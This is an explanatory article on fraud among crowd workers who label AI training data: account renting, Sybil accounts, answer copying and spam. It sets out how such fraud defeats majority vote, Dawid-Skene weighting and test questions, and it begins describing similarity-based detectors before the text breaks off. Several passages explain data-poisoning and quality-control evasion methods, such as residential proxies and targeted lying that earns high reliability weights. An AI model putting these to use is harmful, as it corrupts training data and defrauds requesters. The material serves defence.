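# Detecting Collusion, Fake Accounts and Bots Among Crowd Workers Who Label Data for AI

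## How human-labelling pipelines work and what collusion, fake accounts and bots are

Data labelling means attaching answers to raw material so that a machine-learning system can learn from it. A labeller might name the animal in a photograph, mark a comment as abusive, or pick the better of two chatbot replies. Developers need more of these answers than their own staff can supply, so they buy many of them from crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 25,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for such tasks, supplied the roughly 14 million annotations in ImageNet, the photograph collection behind much of the progress in computer vision.

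The buyer usually does not know the workers and has no answer key, so the standard approach is to have several workers label the same item and trust the labels on which they agree. Agreement is good evidence when each worker has examined the item and decided alone, but it is much weaker evidence when one worker has copied another, one person controls three of the accounts, or a program produced the labels.

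### One photograph, from posting to training

*Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual vocabulary. A requester publishes a task on a platform, workers carry it out, and the requester or the platform checks their output before paying. Suppose the task is to say whether a photograph shows a butterfly or a moth. The requester writes the question, sets the price and asks for, say, five answers per photograph, which is called repeated labelling. Having every worker label every photograph would cost too much, so each worker labels only some of them, and any two workers have even fewer in common.

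Label aggregation then turns the five answers into one. The simplest method is majority vote, which picks the label that the most workers chose. The requester then trains a classifier on the photographs and the aggregated labels, treating those labels as correct. Neural networks can fit wrong labels as well as right ones, and they then do worse on new photographs. Some newer systems skip the separate aggregation step and train on all the individual answers, estimating each worker's reliability during training.

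Many requesters also mix in test questions, whose answers they already know, and drop workers who get too many wrong. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, describe this as the default check on many platforms. They also point out that many tasks have no set of known answers, and that test questions are costly for tasks that do.

A single score on test questions hides something useful, because a worker may be excellent with butterflies and poor with moths. A confusion matrix records the difference. Here is one for an invented worker who leans towards "butterfly":

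| True label | Answers "butterfly" | Answers "moth" |
|---|---|---|
| Butterfly | 90% | 10% |
| Moth | 40% | 60% |

A perfect worker would have 100% in the top left and bottom right cells. Someone who clicks without looking would have two identical rows, because their answers don't depend on the photograph.

Filling in such a table seems to require the true labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do without them. Their problem was medical: patient records contain errors, and often nobody has the true response to compare them with. Their method, now the standard aggregation model, runs in a loop:

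1. Guess the true labels. A majority vote will do.
2. Compare each worker's answers with the guess, and fill in that worker's confusion matrix. Estimate how common each label is.
3. Use the matrices to calculate, for every item, how probable each label is.
4. Go back to step 2 with the improved guess, and stop when the numbers settle.

The loop can settle on a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood, so the first guess matters.

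The model can favour an answer that most workers didn't give. Suppose two workers with the matrix above both answer "butterfly", and a third, who is right 95% of the time on either insect, answers "moth". If the photograph shows a butterfly, the chance of those three answers is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05, or about 0.04. If it shows a moth, the chance is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 0.15. If the two insects are equally common, the model gives "moth" a probability of about 79%.

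How much this helps varies by dataset. Ibrahim and colleagues compare methods on three datasets that Mechanical Turk workers labelled. Replacing majority vote with the Dawid–Skene model cut the share of wrong labels from 34.85% to 30.02% on the first, from 21.29% to 12.03% on the second, and from 10.31% to 7.25% on the third.

### One comparison, up to the reward model

Chatbots need a different kind of label, because a story or a piece of advice seldom has one correct version. Workers instead make preference comparisons, judging which of two model answers is better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one such pipeline, built at the chipmaker Nvidia.

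An item starts as a request that a real user typed to a chatbot. Two different language models each write a reply. Three to five annotators then each independently choose one of seven options. Six form a scale from −3 (the first reply is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and the seventh is that neither reply is valid. Annotators justify their choice in a sentence or two. They may search the web but may not use a language model.

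If any annotator votes "neither", Nvidia removes the item. Otherwise it keeps the three scores that are closest together, discards the item if those span more than two points, and rounds their average to a whole number. It leaves out items whose rounded average is zero and trains a reward model on the rest. A reward model is a network that takes a reply and outputs a single number, which is higher for the kind of reply that annotators preferred.

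From then on, the reward model replaces the annotators. Another model generates replies, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the first of these models so that its replies score higher. In Nvidia's best run, this raised the score of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model, from 62.4 to 87.0 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts. The dataset used for that run has about 40,000 comparisons, so the judgements of a fairly small group of people influence every reply that a model trained this way generates.

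Keeping the three closest of five scores is a sensible defence against one careless annotator. But if one person owns three of the accounts and gives the same score from each, the rule keeps those three scores, because they are identical, and discards the two honest ones.

### The assumption underneath

These ways of combining answers lean on one assumption: workers err independently once the true label is fixed. Take only the photographs that really show moths. Within that set, learning that one worker answered "butterfly" should give no hint about what another answered. For three workers with answers a₁, a₂ and a₃, and a true label y, the Dawid–Skene model writes it like this:

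Pr(a₁, a₂, a₃ | y) = Pr(a₁ | y) × Pr(a₂ | y) × Pr(a₃ | y)

Under this assumption, competent workers still agree most of the time because they are looking at the same moth. It rules out a tendency to make the *same mistakes on the same items* more often than their separate error rates would produce.

The multiplication in the butterfly example relied on this assumption. If the second worker had copied the first, the model would have counted one opinion twice, in favour of the less likely label. Leaving out the second 0.9 and the second 0.4 raises the probability of "moth" from 79% to 89%.

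Ibrahim and colleagues cite proofs that, when workers make errors independently, the chance of a wrong label falls exponentially as workers are added, provided that the requester knows how reliable each one is. Copied answers do not reduce that chance.

The assumption can also fail when nobody is colluding. According to the same review, annotators who had similar training may respond alike. A blurred photograph can also lead everyone to make the same mistake. Dependence between two workers' answers therefore suggests copying but falls well short of proving it.

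Test questions can also mislead, because they are scored one worker at a time and a good score is evidence about a worker only if that worker produced the answers.

### Collusion, Sybil attacks and bots

*Collusion* means that workers who should answer independently share or coordinate their answers. In a *Sybil attack*, a term from research on distributed networks, one person or group controls several accounts that the platform counts as different people. A *bot* is software that submits answers in place of the worker, and it can be anything from a simple script to a language model.

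These categories overlap, since a person with twenty accounts may use a script to run them. We may not be able to tell the cause from the answers, only that there is a colluding group, meaning a set of accounts whose answers come from one source. A single bot on a single account need not belong to such a group. Workers who have never met may give answers that share a source, without agreeing to anything, because they pasted the same question into the same language model.

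Chen, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Collusion-Proof Result Inference in Crowdsourcing*, list three forms of collusion. The mildest is duplicated submission, in which a group works out an answer together and every member submits it to get paid. The answer may be good, but the requester has paid for several opinions and received only one. In group plagiarism, one worker does the tasks and the others copy the answers or, at worst, nobody does the tasks and the group submits made-up answers. The third form, spam accounts, is the Sybil attack, in which one worker registers several accounts and submits the same answer through each.

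Collusion, fake accounts and bots all produce repeated answers, but deleting every repeat is unsafe because honest workers also give the same answer when an item is easy or they are experts. Chen and colleagues show this with two made-up examples. In the first, six workers label a photograph of a butterfly, and "leaf" wins with three votes, two of them copied. Deleting the copies restores the right answer. In the second, six other workers label a hummingbird, and four of them independently write "hummingbird". If three of those four are deleted as duplicates, the correct label no longer wins.

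Contact between workers is also weak evidence of collusion. In *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, published by In These Times, the data worker and organiser Krista Pawloski describes how Mechanical Turk workers found one another on Reddit and Facebook, although Amazon meant them to stay anonymous, and shared advice on which requesters treated people well. Technical clues can also mislead. According to Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, the site's security systems could ban workers for sharing an internet address, and some of those workers were relatives in one household. Flagging honest workers as colluding is a *false positive*, and it can cost them income they live on.

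### Pay without work, or a different result

Chen and colleagues say workers collude to earn more money for less effort. Other people want to change the outcome. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish spammers, who answer at random to save effort, from adversaries, who give wrong answers on purpose. For preference comparisons, Shejole and colleagues place both on a single scale from −1 to 1, where 1 is an ideal annotator, 0 is someone choosing at random, and −1 is someone who systematically favours the worse item. The scale rates each worker individually, so it doesn't show whether two of them are working together.

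The motive for cheating affects what signs it leaves. Workers who only want the money do not care which label wins, so any harm to the data is a by-product, and if a colluding group copies from a conscientious member, the labels may even be right. An attacker may instead submit false training data deliberately to change what a model learns, which is called *data poisoning*. Because the attacker cares only about particular labels, they have good reason to answer honestly everywhere else, and a good average record is therefore weak evidence that a worker is honest. Ibrahim and colleagues single out colluding adversaries as an especially hard case because they undermine the independence between workers that aggregation relies on.

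### Where the work happens now

Much of the older research on these problems used data from Mechanical Turk, a site Amazon opened in 2005. Amazon stopped taking new customers in July 2026 and shut the site permanently on 30 September 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Closure FAQs*, 2026). Customers of SageMaker Ground Truth, Amazon's labelling service, lost access to Mechanical Turk's workers that day.

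Demand for labels has moved from Mechanical Turk to other companies. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) names Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific among the companies that now recruit people to train models; Surge AI is another. Mechanical Turk offered more than 500,000 workers, by Amazon's own undated count, at a few cents a task, while the newer firms sell selected workforces and expert judgement. For Nvidia's dataset, for example, Scale AI and a second contractor, Translated, found and managed the annotators, who needed a relevant degree for the science questions and software engineering experience for the code.

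How far to trust the older studies therefore depends on the type of finding. Methods that look only at who gave which answer should carry over best, because a table of answers has the same form wherever the workers are. But these methods need pairs of workers who have answered many of the same items. Nvidia's 40,000 comparisons, with three to five answers each, average only about 20 to 30 answers per annotator across more than 6,400 people. The real spread is surely uneven, but that is still little data for comparing any two annotators.

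Cheating rates measured in one group of workers are a poor guide to rates in another. The rate on an open site that paid cents could be higher or lower than the rate in a vetted pool of graduates, because screening keeps out casual spammers but better pay makes an approved account more worth buying. Most older work also dates from a time when workers who copied answers copied them from other people. That had changed by 2023, when researchers in Switzerland found that as many as 46% of workers on Mechanical Turk used AI models to help with their jobs, according to The Next Web.

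## How account selling, answer sharing and spam are organised

Outlier, a platform owned by the labelling company Scale AI, pays workers the customary rate in their own country, so two people can earn very different amounts for the same task. Because the rate is tied to the account, someone in Nairobi who logs in through a Canadian's account earns the Canadian rate, which makes that account worth paying for.

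AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an undercover investigation by the reporters Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, describes two arrangements. In one, a worker in a country such as India or the Philippines buys a European or American account and keeps the wages. In the other, the owner keeps the account and hires a "tasker" abroad to do the work, and they split the pay.

One seller told the reporters about an account that paid $35 an hour. If that was true, a tasker on a 40% share would earn $14 an hour and the owner would get $21 without doing the work. Even the smaller share can be more than taskers would earn elsewhere. The Decoder, in *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya using WhatsApp*, relays a report that Kenyans who label video for Chinese companies earn as little as $5.42 for a shift of up to 12 hours. A tasker on $14 an hour would make that in under 25 minutes,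 though $5.42 is the bottom of the range and the work is of a different kind.

People share accounts in other kinds of gig work too. Family members may take turns on one account, and delivery riders rent theirs out or sometimes lend them free to friends who have no right to work. In *For Sale on Facebook*, the Tech Transparency Project found 80 Facebook groups that trade in driver accounts for Uber, DoorDash and similar apps. The groups had more than 800,000 members in total. A rider with a rented account still has to be in the right city, whereas a labeller can be on another continent.

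### Getting past the sign-up checks

Labelling companies want to add workers quickly, so they automate sign-up. According to AlgorithmWatch, a new worker gives a name, address and phone number, confirms the phone number through a link, and supplies an identity document, tax details and a payment method, usually PayPal. Once the company has verified these details, the account is "ready to task", a phrase that sellers repeat in their advertisements.

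To pass as a resident of another country, a worker needs a resident's identity and an internet connection that seems to come from that country. A virtual private network (VPN) sends traffic through its provider's servers, but the internet addresses of those servers are well known, and platforms block them. A *residential proxy* sends the traffic through a home internet connection instead, so the worker seems to be connecting from a household in, for example, Madrid.

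The identity can come from a willing account owner or from theft. Mercor has recruited 50,000 lawyers, scientists, programmers and other specialists to produce training data, according to Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026). Multiple sources told Forbes that Mercor's staff suspected North Korean operatives of using stolen credentials to pass its identity checks and work there. These suspicions don't show how many such workers there were or what they submitted.

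Fraud can also start inside the company. Former Mercor employees told Forbes that a manager had signed up his father and brother as specialists and paid them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. Mercor says it recovered the money. The case concerns payments, so we can't infer from it whether anyone submitted false labels.

### AlgorithmWatch's undercover deals

Bird and Schepers started from a Facebook post that promised more than $1,000 a week and showed a screenshot of an Outlier dashboard. The post linked to "Remotask Accounts", a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 people. The group was named after Remotasks, another Scale AI platform, but nothing suggested an official connection. The reporters joined as "Bartolome", with a Spanish phone number.

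"Felix", an account seller with a Kenyan phone number, got in touch. He wanted to open an Outlier account in the name of someone in Spain, and asked for Bartolome's address and phone number. He then began the application through a Spanish residential proxy. A text message reached the Spanish phone, and Outlier's system asked for photo ID. The reporters stopped there, so they saw the method work only as far as the identity check. Felix also claimed to prepare ten false accounts a day for work, but the reporters did not see him complete one.

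Bartolome then tried to buy an account. "Rehan" offered the supposed $35-an-hour account for $70, with a proxy included. After Bartolome paid through the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, Rehan asked for another $30 for a "fraud extension". Bartolome paid that too, but refused when Rehan asked for $50 more, and never got an account. The price was suspicious, since an account that really paid $35 an hour would earn back the $70 in two hours. Some of the accounts on sale probably don't exist, so counting advertisements would overstate the size of the trade.

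For a second experiment, the reporters posed as "Tudor", a Romanian who advertised on Facebook for Outlier taskers and offered them 40% of the earnings. "Sanjib", from India, instead offered him access to an Indian account for $25. Few people want Indian accounts because the pay rates are low. The other six who replied were from Kenya, where Remotasks had operated on a large scale until March 2024. When it left, it locked every Kenyan worker out of their account, according to CBS News, so the country has many experienced labellers without an account.

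Some of the Kenyans gave Tudor more proof than others. "Victor" showed a Canadian account that he said he had worked on the week before, and said its owner gave him 50%. "Jonathan", a mathematics specialist in Nairobi, sent images with dates, project names and the internet address of the Italian proxy he used. The only evidence for "Mugo"'s claims is his own messages. He claimed to run a team of taskers and to be a project coordinator at Remotasks. The reporters thought the Remotasks job unlikely because the company had left Kenya. He also said that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

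Mugo was sure that his proxies were not the cause, but he admitted that he didn't know what was, so his certainty is weak evidence. Victor thought that people lose accounts because they submit poor work. Outlier's statement to AlgorithmWatch is compatible with either man's view. The company said that every contributor must pass identity verification before getting work, that its safeguards include "real-time behavioral signals and fraud detection", and that it promptly investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them where necessary. Some European workers object to this kind of tracking. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports five privacy complaints about it, which Scale AI rejects.

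The reporters asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the people doing the tasks, but Outlier didn't answer that in its statement. Checking an identity document before the first task cannot establish this, because when an account is rented, the document is genuine and its owner is cooperating. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier told the reporters that the company had started banning significantly more people and was investigating the Facebook rings.

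### Facebook groups and Scale AI's own records

Business Insider, in *AI training is booming*, found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake AI training accounts, and more sellers on WhatsApp and Telegram. Buyers and sellers in these groups mention Outlier most, but the reporters also saw people trading accounts for CrowdGen, Echolabs and Prolific. After Business Insider alerted Meta, which owns Facebook, Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content and said it was still investigating. Meta also bought 49% of Scale AI, a labelling company, in June 2025. The leading labelling companies forbid reselling accounts and say they have safeguards against it.

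A hundred groups show that the trade extends well beyond one WhatsApp chat. But their number is a poor measure of the trade's size, because one person can join many groups and, as with Rehan, a seller may have nothing to sell. Scale AI's internal documents are better evidence because they concern cases the company had noticed. Business Insider found from these documents that Scale had been fighting fraudulent accounts, duplicate accounts and VPN misuse for years.

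Duplicate accounts and VPN use do different kinds of harm. Someone with duplicate accounts may be running a Sybil attack, while someone on a VPN may have only one account but be in the wrong country. Scale fought both problems for years, but that doesn't show how common either was, and a company's own records leave out everyone it failed to notice.

Scale has also barred people in some countries from certain projects to reduce cheating. This probably creates some of the demand for rented accounts, because an honest labeller in a barred country has no legitimate way to do the work. Ukoh (2026), in *How TikTok Killed the Outlier AI Hustle*, describes Nigerians who quietly got round Outlier's location limits for months. TikTok creators then published step-by-step VPN guides with screenshots of their earnings, and many new accounts appeared. Outlier paused access and demanded strict proof of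 location, which shut out both newcomers and experienced annotators. Ukoh says Outlier froze "thousands of accounts" but gives no source for the number, and the piece is a commentary that includes no reply from the company.

### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

A rented account earns money only while it stays open, so a tasker has some reason to do decent work. Spammers instead submit as much as they can before anyone stops them. Blum investigated such spam for the business magazine Inc. in *Scale AI's efforts to train Google's Gemini were flooded with "spammy behavior"*, using internal documents about Scale's work for Google.

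Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, recounts Inc.'s findings about Bulba Experts, a Scale programme in which specialists were supposed to help train Google's AI systems. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with what documents described as spam: gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes", meaning explanations written by a chatbot. Chatbot text was so common that supervisors were advised to run entries through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect it. Memos and guidelines called for rejecting or removing contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela.

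Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers got paid because reviewers couldn't catch them all, and that some of those who were caught came back through a VPN. A former queue manager at Remotasks, whose job was to review and approve the work, said that clients asked for people with certain degrees but nobody verified the degrees. The manager also said that the team that assigned contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" on the manager's team, and that the new arrivals spammed every task.

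Scale disputes the story. Its spokesperson, Joe Osborne, told Inc. that the story contained so many inaccuracies that it was "hard to keep track" (quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management*, 2025). He said the documents showed that Scale had clear safeguards to detect and remove spam before anything went to customers.

Osborne's defence concerns the data that Google received, while the contractors described what people submitted and were paid for. Scale could therefore have paid many spammers and still filtered out much of what they wrote. It is less likely to have filtered out all of it if, as the queue manager said, there weren't enough people to track the spammers down. Neither side gave a figure for how much spam reached Google.

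The figure of 800 is one person's recollection, and the manager doesn't say how many honest contributors were on the same team. There is also no sign that the 800 knew each other, and strangers who each type their own nonsense are not colluding. The manager says they arrived together because Scale assigned them together.

### From accounts to labels

None of these investigations measured the share of labels affected, and the number of suspect accounts is a poor substitute. When a tasker rents one Canadian account and works carefully, the tasker and the owner commit identity fraud by deceiving Outlier about who is doing the work, but a requester who asks for five opinions still gets five. A Nigerian who uses a VPN to reach a single account doesn't reduce the number of opinions either.

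Renting can still do damage. If the owner has a chemistry degree and the tasker does not, the client is paying for expertise it isn't getting. A change of worker also makes an account's past scores misleading. Suppose two relatives share an account equally, and one labels 95% of items correctly and the other 60%. The account will be right about 78% of the time, which is not the accuracy of either relative, and the Dawid–Skene model will fit one confusion matrix to their combined labels.

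AlgorithmWatch's reporters saw people trade access to accounts rather than answers. Sharing answers would be a further step, but a team like Mugo's already has most of what it would need to produce the duplicated submissions that Chen and colleagues described, because it has a leader and a way for members to message each other. If his 40 accounts existed, they could have represented 40 people judging separately, one person answering 40 times, or anything in between.

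Even in the worst case, the effect on the labels depends on how many other accounts work on the project. Suppose 40 accounts always give the same answer, and the platform picks five accounts at random for each item. If the project has 400 accounts in total, the group will supply at least three of the five answers, and so decide a majority vote, on about 0.8% of items. With only 100 accounts in total, it will do so on about 31%.

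Measuring the real share would require picking accounts at random, finding out who operated each one, and counting the items that the same operator or team had answered more than once. Only the platforms have the records to do this, and the companies' replies to AlgorithmWatch and Inc. don't include such a count.

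## Why majority votes and test questions fail against coordinated workers

If five workers each answer two-choice questions correctly 70% of the time and decide independently, the majority is right on about 84% of questions. But if one person runs three of the five accounts and submits the same answer from each, those three votes always win, so the majority is right only as often as that person, 70% of the time.

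A smaller group also does damage. If two of the five workers share an answer, they lose the vote only when the other three all oppose them, and the majority is right 78% of the time.

Nobody in this example lies or works badly. Five independent workers all agree on 17% of questions, and those answers are right 99% of the time. With three copied answers, all five agree on 37% of questions, so the requester would probably think that quality had improved, but those answers are right only 93% of the time.

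### The effective number of labels

Statisticians describe this loss with an effective number of labels, meaning the number of independent labels whose average would vary as much as the average of the labels the requester actually has:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of labels, and ρ is the average correlation between two workers' errors. The correlation is 0 if one worker's mistakes don't help predict another's, and 1 if the two workers always make the same mistakes.

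*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), a paper about drawing many answers from one language model, derives how correlation affects the variance of an average. Suppose each of n labels scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, each score has variance v, and any two scores have correlation ρ. The variance of the total is then the sum of n variances of v and n(n − 1) covariances of ρv. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For independent labels it would be v/n, so the correlation in effect divides n by 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

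Five workers make ten pairs. If three of the workers are copies, three pairs have a correlation of 1 and the other seven have a correlation of 0, so the average correlation ρ is 0.3 and the effective number of workers is 5/2.2, or about 2.3.

The effective number describes how much the average vote varies, but *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) cautions that it does not determine how often the majority is right. Suppose all five workers copy a single answer on a random 30% of questions and decide independently on the rest. Then ρ is still 0.3 and the effective number is still 2.3, but the majority is right 80% of the time instead of 70%. The majority's accuracy depends on how often enough workers copy the same answer to decide the vote.

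If the requester calculated ρ from raw labels, two honest experts would look like copies. When two independent workers are each right 90% of the time, and butterflies and moths are equally common, their labels have a correlation of 0.64 overall but 0 among the moths alone. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) therefore calculates ρ separately for each true answer. A requester can do this only for items whose answers are known.

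Shared mistakes can weaken a majority vote even when no one copies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families judge, without communicating, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right on 72% of 1,000 items, compared with about 94% expected from independent voters with the same error rates. On the 319 items where all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. People's mistakes overlap too, and Kohli estimates that ten human labels on this kind of task are worth between four and six independent ones.

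### How the Dawid–Skene model comes to trust copies

*Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) explains that taking logarithms turns the Dawid–Skene model's calculation into a weighted vote. On a question with two equally common answers, a worker who is right with probability *a*, whichever answer is correct, gets the weight log(*a* / (1 − *a*)). A worker who guesses gets 0, one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, and one who is right 90% of the time gets 2.2.

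The model has to estimate a from the workers' agreement with its own current guess, and copies agree with one another. Go back to the case of two copies and three honest workers, all of them right 70% of the time, and suppose they answer a large number of questions:

1. The model starts from the majority vote, which is right on 78% of questions.
2. It compares each worker with that vote. A copy always brings a second vote with it, so it is on the winning side 88% of the time. An honest worker is on the winning side 70% of the time.
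3. It converts these figures into weights of about 2.0 for each copy and 0.86 for each honest worker. The pair now has a total weight of 4.0, and the three honest workers have 2.6.
4. It votes again with these weights, and the pair wins even when all three honest workers oppose it. At the next comparison the copies therefore look better still, at 96%, and their weight grows again.

The loop settles on an estimated accuracy of almost 100% for the copies and 58% for the honest workers. The 58% is how often an honest worker agrees with the shared answer. The model's labels are right 70% of the time, down from 78% for the plain vote it started with.

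This doesn't always happen. If the three honest workers are right 90% of the time, they agree with one another often enough to start with an estimated accuracy of 88%, compared with 78% for the copies, and can still outvote the pair. The risk is greatest when the honest workers are mediocre, which is also when a requester has most reason to use a weighted model. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) makes the general point that the Dawid–Skene model is better when its assumptions hold, but majority voting is more robust when they don't.

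An experiment in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2023) separates copying from bad work. The researchers added simulated workers, who labelled every item at random, to four real datasets until these workers supplied half of all the labels. In one version, each added worker picked a random label independently. In the other, they all submitted the same random label for each item. The added workers were equally useless in both versions, which differed only in whether they shared answers.

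The Dawid–Skene model and GLAD, a related model that also estimates each item's difficulty, withstood the independent spammers. When the added workers shared their answers, both models and majority vote lost accuracy on all four datasets. Ueda and colleagues reduced the loss by giving less weight to workers who answer a large share of the items. This helped because the simulated colluders answered every item, but it would also penalise an honest person who works a lot, and a group could avoid much of the penalty by spreading its work over many accounts.

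Kohli's language models made overlapping errors without any copying. On their labels, the Dawid–Skene model did worse than majority vote on one dataset (70.7% against 72.0%), better on another (89.5% against 88.7%), and about the same on the other two. Dependence between workers therefore doesn't reliably make Dawid–Skene worse than majority vote, but it can remove most of its advantage.

### When workers set out to change the labels

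*Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared how well eight aggregation methods withstand data poisoning, using two real datasets of yes-or-no questions. In one, workers judged whether two product descriptions referred to the same product, and each question received three answers. In the other, they judged whether a tweet about a company was positive, and each question received twenty.

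In the simplest attack, the added workers always gave the wrong answer. Majority vote lost accuracy steadily as their share grew. The Dawid–Skene model was much more accurate at first, because it can easily detect workers who are always wrong and give their answers negative weight. On the product questions, the area under its accuracy curve was about 30% larger than majority vote's over the range from 0% to 30% attackers. But its accuracy fell to zero somewhere between 40% and 50% attackers. This is probably because always-wrong workers all give the same answer to a two-way question, so once there are enough of them, the model treats them as reliable and reverses the honest workers' votes.

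The ranking of methods changed when the attackers lied only about chosen items (a fifth of the product questions and a tenth of the tweets) and answered the rest truthfully. The Dawid–Skene model became one of the weakest methods on the chosen items, because the attackers' truthful answers on the other items had earned them high weights. Its overall accuracy rose as attackers joined, because most of their answers were true. A requester who checked a random sample of labels could easily have concluded that the new workers were an improvement.

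Two other methods withstood this attack best: a neural network that doesn't score workers explicitly, and a version of majority vote that penalises workers over disputed items. Collecting more answers per question also helped with every method. But when Tahmasebian and colleagues assumed attackers who knew the method and could see everyone else's answers, a much smaller share of attackers was enough to reduce every method's accuracy to zero.

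Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, had made the same generous assumption about what attackers know, and targeted the Dawid–Skene model. The attack did the most damage on a dataset in which workers judged whether smiles in photographs were genuine, with about eight labels for each of 2,134 photographs. When 27% of the workers were malicious, nearly half of the model's final labels changed. Two malicious workers, who supplied 250 labels each and made up 3% of the workforce, changed more than 10% of the final labels. Workers who always contradicted everyone else had little effect because the model gave them low reliability scores, whereas it rated the successful attackers as high-quality workers.

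These figures count changed labels, not lost accuracy. On a two-way question, changing a wrong label makes it right, which is why Tahmasebian and colleagues measured accuracy against known answers. The results also depend heavily on the task. The same attack changed at most about 2% of the labels on the tweets, which had twenty labels each. The number of labels can't be the whole explanation, since the product questions had only three each and were still affected less than the smile photographs. People probably disagree more about whether a smile is genuine, so one or two votes decide the outcome for many photographs.

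### Why test questions leak

Test questions compare a worker with a known answer instead of with other workers, but this avoids these problems only while workers can't tell test questions from the rest. Test questions are costly to make, so requesters make a small set and show each one to many workers, whereas an ordinary question goes to perhaps three or five. A worker who sees each test question once can't notice this difference, but workers who pool what they have seen can notice which questions keep coming back.

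In *All That Glitters is Gold*, Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018) estimated how much work such a group could avoid. They replayed the records of two real jobs in which workers sorted sentences by policy area, and simulated workers who answered carefully only when a question was probably a test. The platform's cut-off was 70% accuracy on test questions.

The larger job had 230 workers and 13,371 questions, of which 4.3% were tests. The simulated workers' accuracy dropped by about 4% and never went below the cut-off, even though they gave proper attention to only half the questions. The other job had 336 workers and an unusually high share of test questions, 12.4%. Average accuracy also stayed above 70% there. When the researchers reduced the share of tests to a more typical 4.4%, or collected fewer answers per question, workers needed to answer only about two questions in ten. Returning to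 12.4% would add an estimated 54% to the cost of the labels, so writing more tests is an expensive fix.

The simulations assumed that every worker on the job took part, so they show the worst case. In a follow-up paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020) calculate that the time saved would be negligible if only 10% of workers pooled what they saw.

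They also tested it with 244 real workers, who classified customer reviews of shoes and clothes. Some had a tool that marked every test question. These workers spent longer on the marked questions but didn't neglect the others, and average accuracy rose from 79.4% to 87.3%. When the tool missed a third of the test questions, the workers did no better or worse than people without it. So knowing which questions are tests does not by itself make people cheat. But the workers knew that the requester had supplied the tool, so this is weak evidence about a group that secretly organises to save time.

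Even if test questions stayed secret, one competent person with three accounts would pass on all three. Requesters can aim test questions at accounts they already suspect of working together, as part of the search for such groups.

### Filtering by agreement with the majority

A requester with no test questions can still compare each worker with the others and remove those who rarely agree. Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Brexit Means Brexit*, where eight Mechanical Turk workers labelled each Reddit post or comment as pro-Brexit, anti-Brexit or neither. The researchers accepted only people with at least 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rating of 98% or more, but found that a few prolific workers were labelling without reading. According to the researchers, these workers had high ratings because many requesters fear bad reviews and seldom reject work.

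They then calculated how often each worker agreed with the majority of the other seven, and removed everyone below 0.25. In the two affected batches, the share of labels that matched the majority rose from 75% to 87% and from 71% to 91%. These figures exclude items on which fewer than five of the eight labels agreed, about two-thirds of the items in the second batch after the clean-up. With every item included, the share rose from 67% to 76% and from 60% to 72%. Some increase was inevitable, because removing people who disagree raises agreement whether or not they were wrong.

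The cut-off also catches only some careless workers. Someone who picks one of three labels at random will agree with any majority about a third of the time, which is above 0.25. About 78% of the items in the finished dataset were "neither", so a worker who clicked "neither" every time would have a high agreement score. For later batches, the researchers admitted only workers who had at least 20 labels and an agreement of 0.5 or more. That rule excludes most random clickers but would still admit someone who always clicks "neither".

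Nothing suggests that the careless workers in this study were coordinating. If they had been, the filter could have removed the honest workers instead. Suppose that five of the eight accounts on every item belong to one group and submit the same label. When a group member is scored against the other seven workers, four of those seven are also members and form a majority, so every member gets a perfect score of 1. When an honest worker is scored, the other seven include all five members, so the score measures only how often that worker agrees with the group. If the group always answered "pro-Brexit", the final label for fewer than 5% of items, the honest workers would score far below 0.25. The filter would remove all three, and the rule for later batches would then reserve the remaining work for the group.

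## Finding colluders by the similarity of their answers

Workers who copy from one another tend to agree more closely than independent people would, and a requester can search for that excess agreement. In *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing*, KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen (2014) used this idea to build FINDCOLLUDERS, a simple detector for jobs in which people rate products from 1 to 10. Such ratings are opinions, so a requester can't test workers with questions that have a known correct answer. They looked for groups that want to be paid without doing the work, in which one member rates the products and the others copy those ratings with small changes to hide the copying.

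The method has four steps:

1. For each product, subtract the average rating from every individual rating. What remains is how far each rater was above or below the average.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity of these remainders for every pair of raters.
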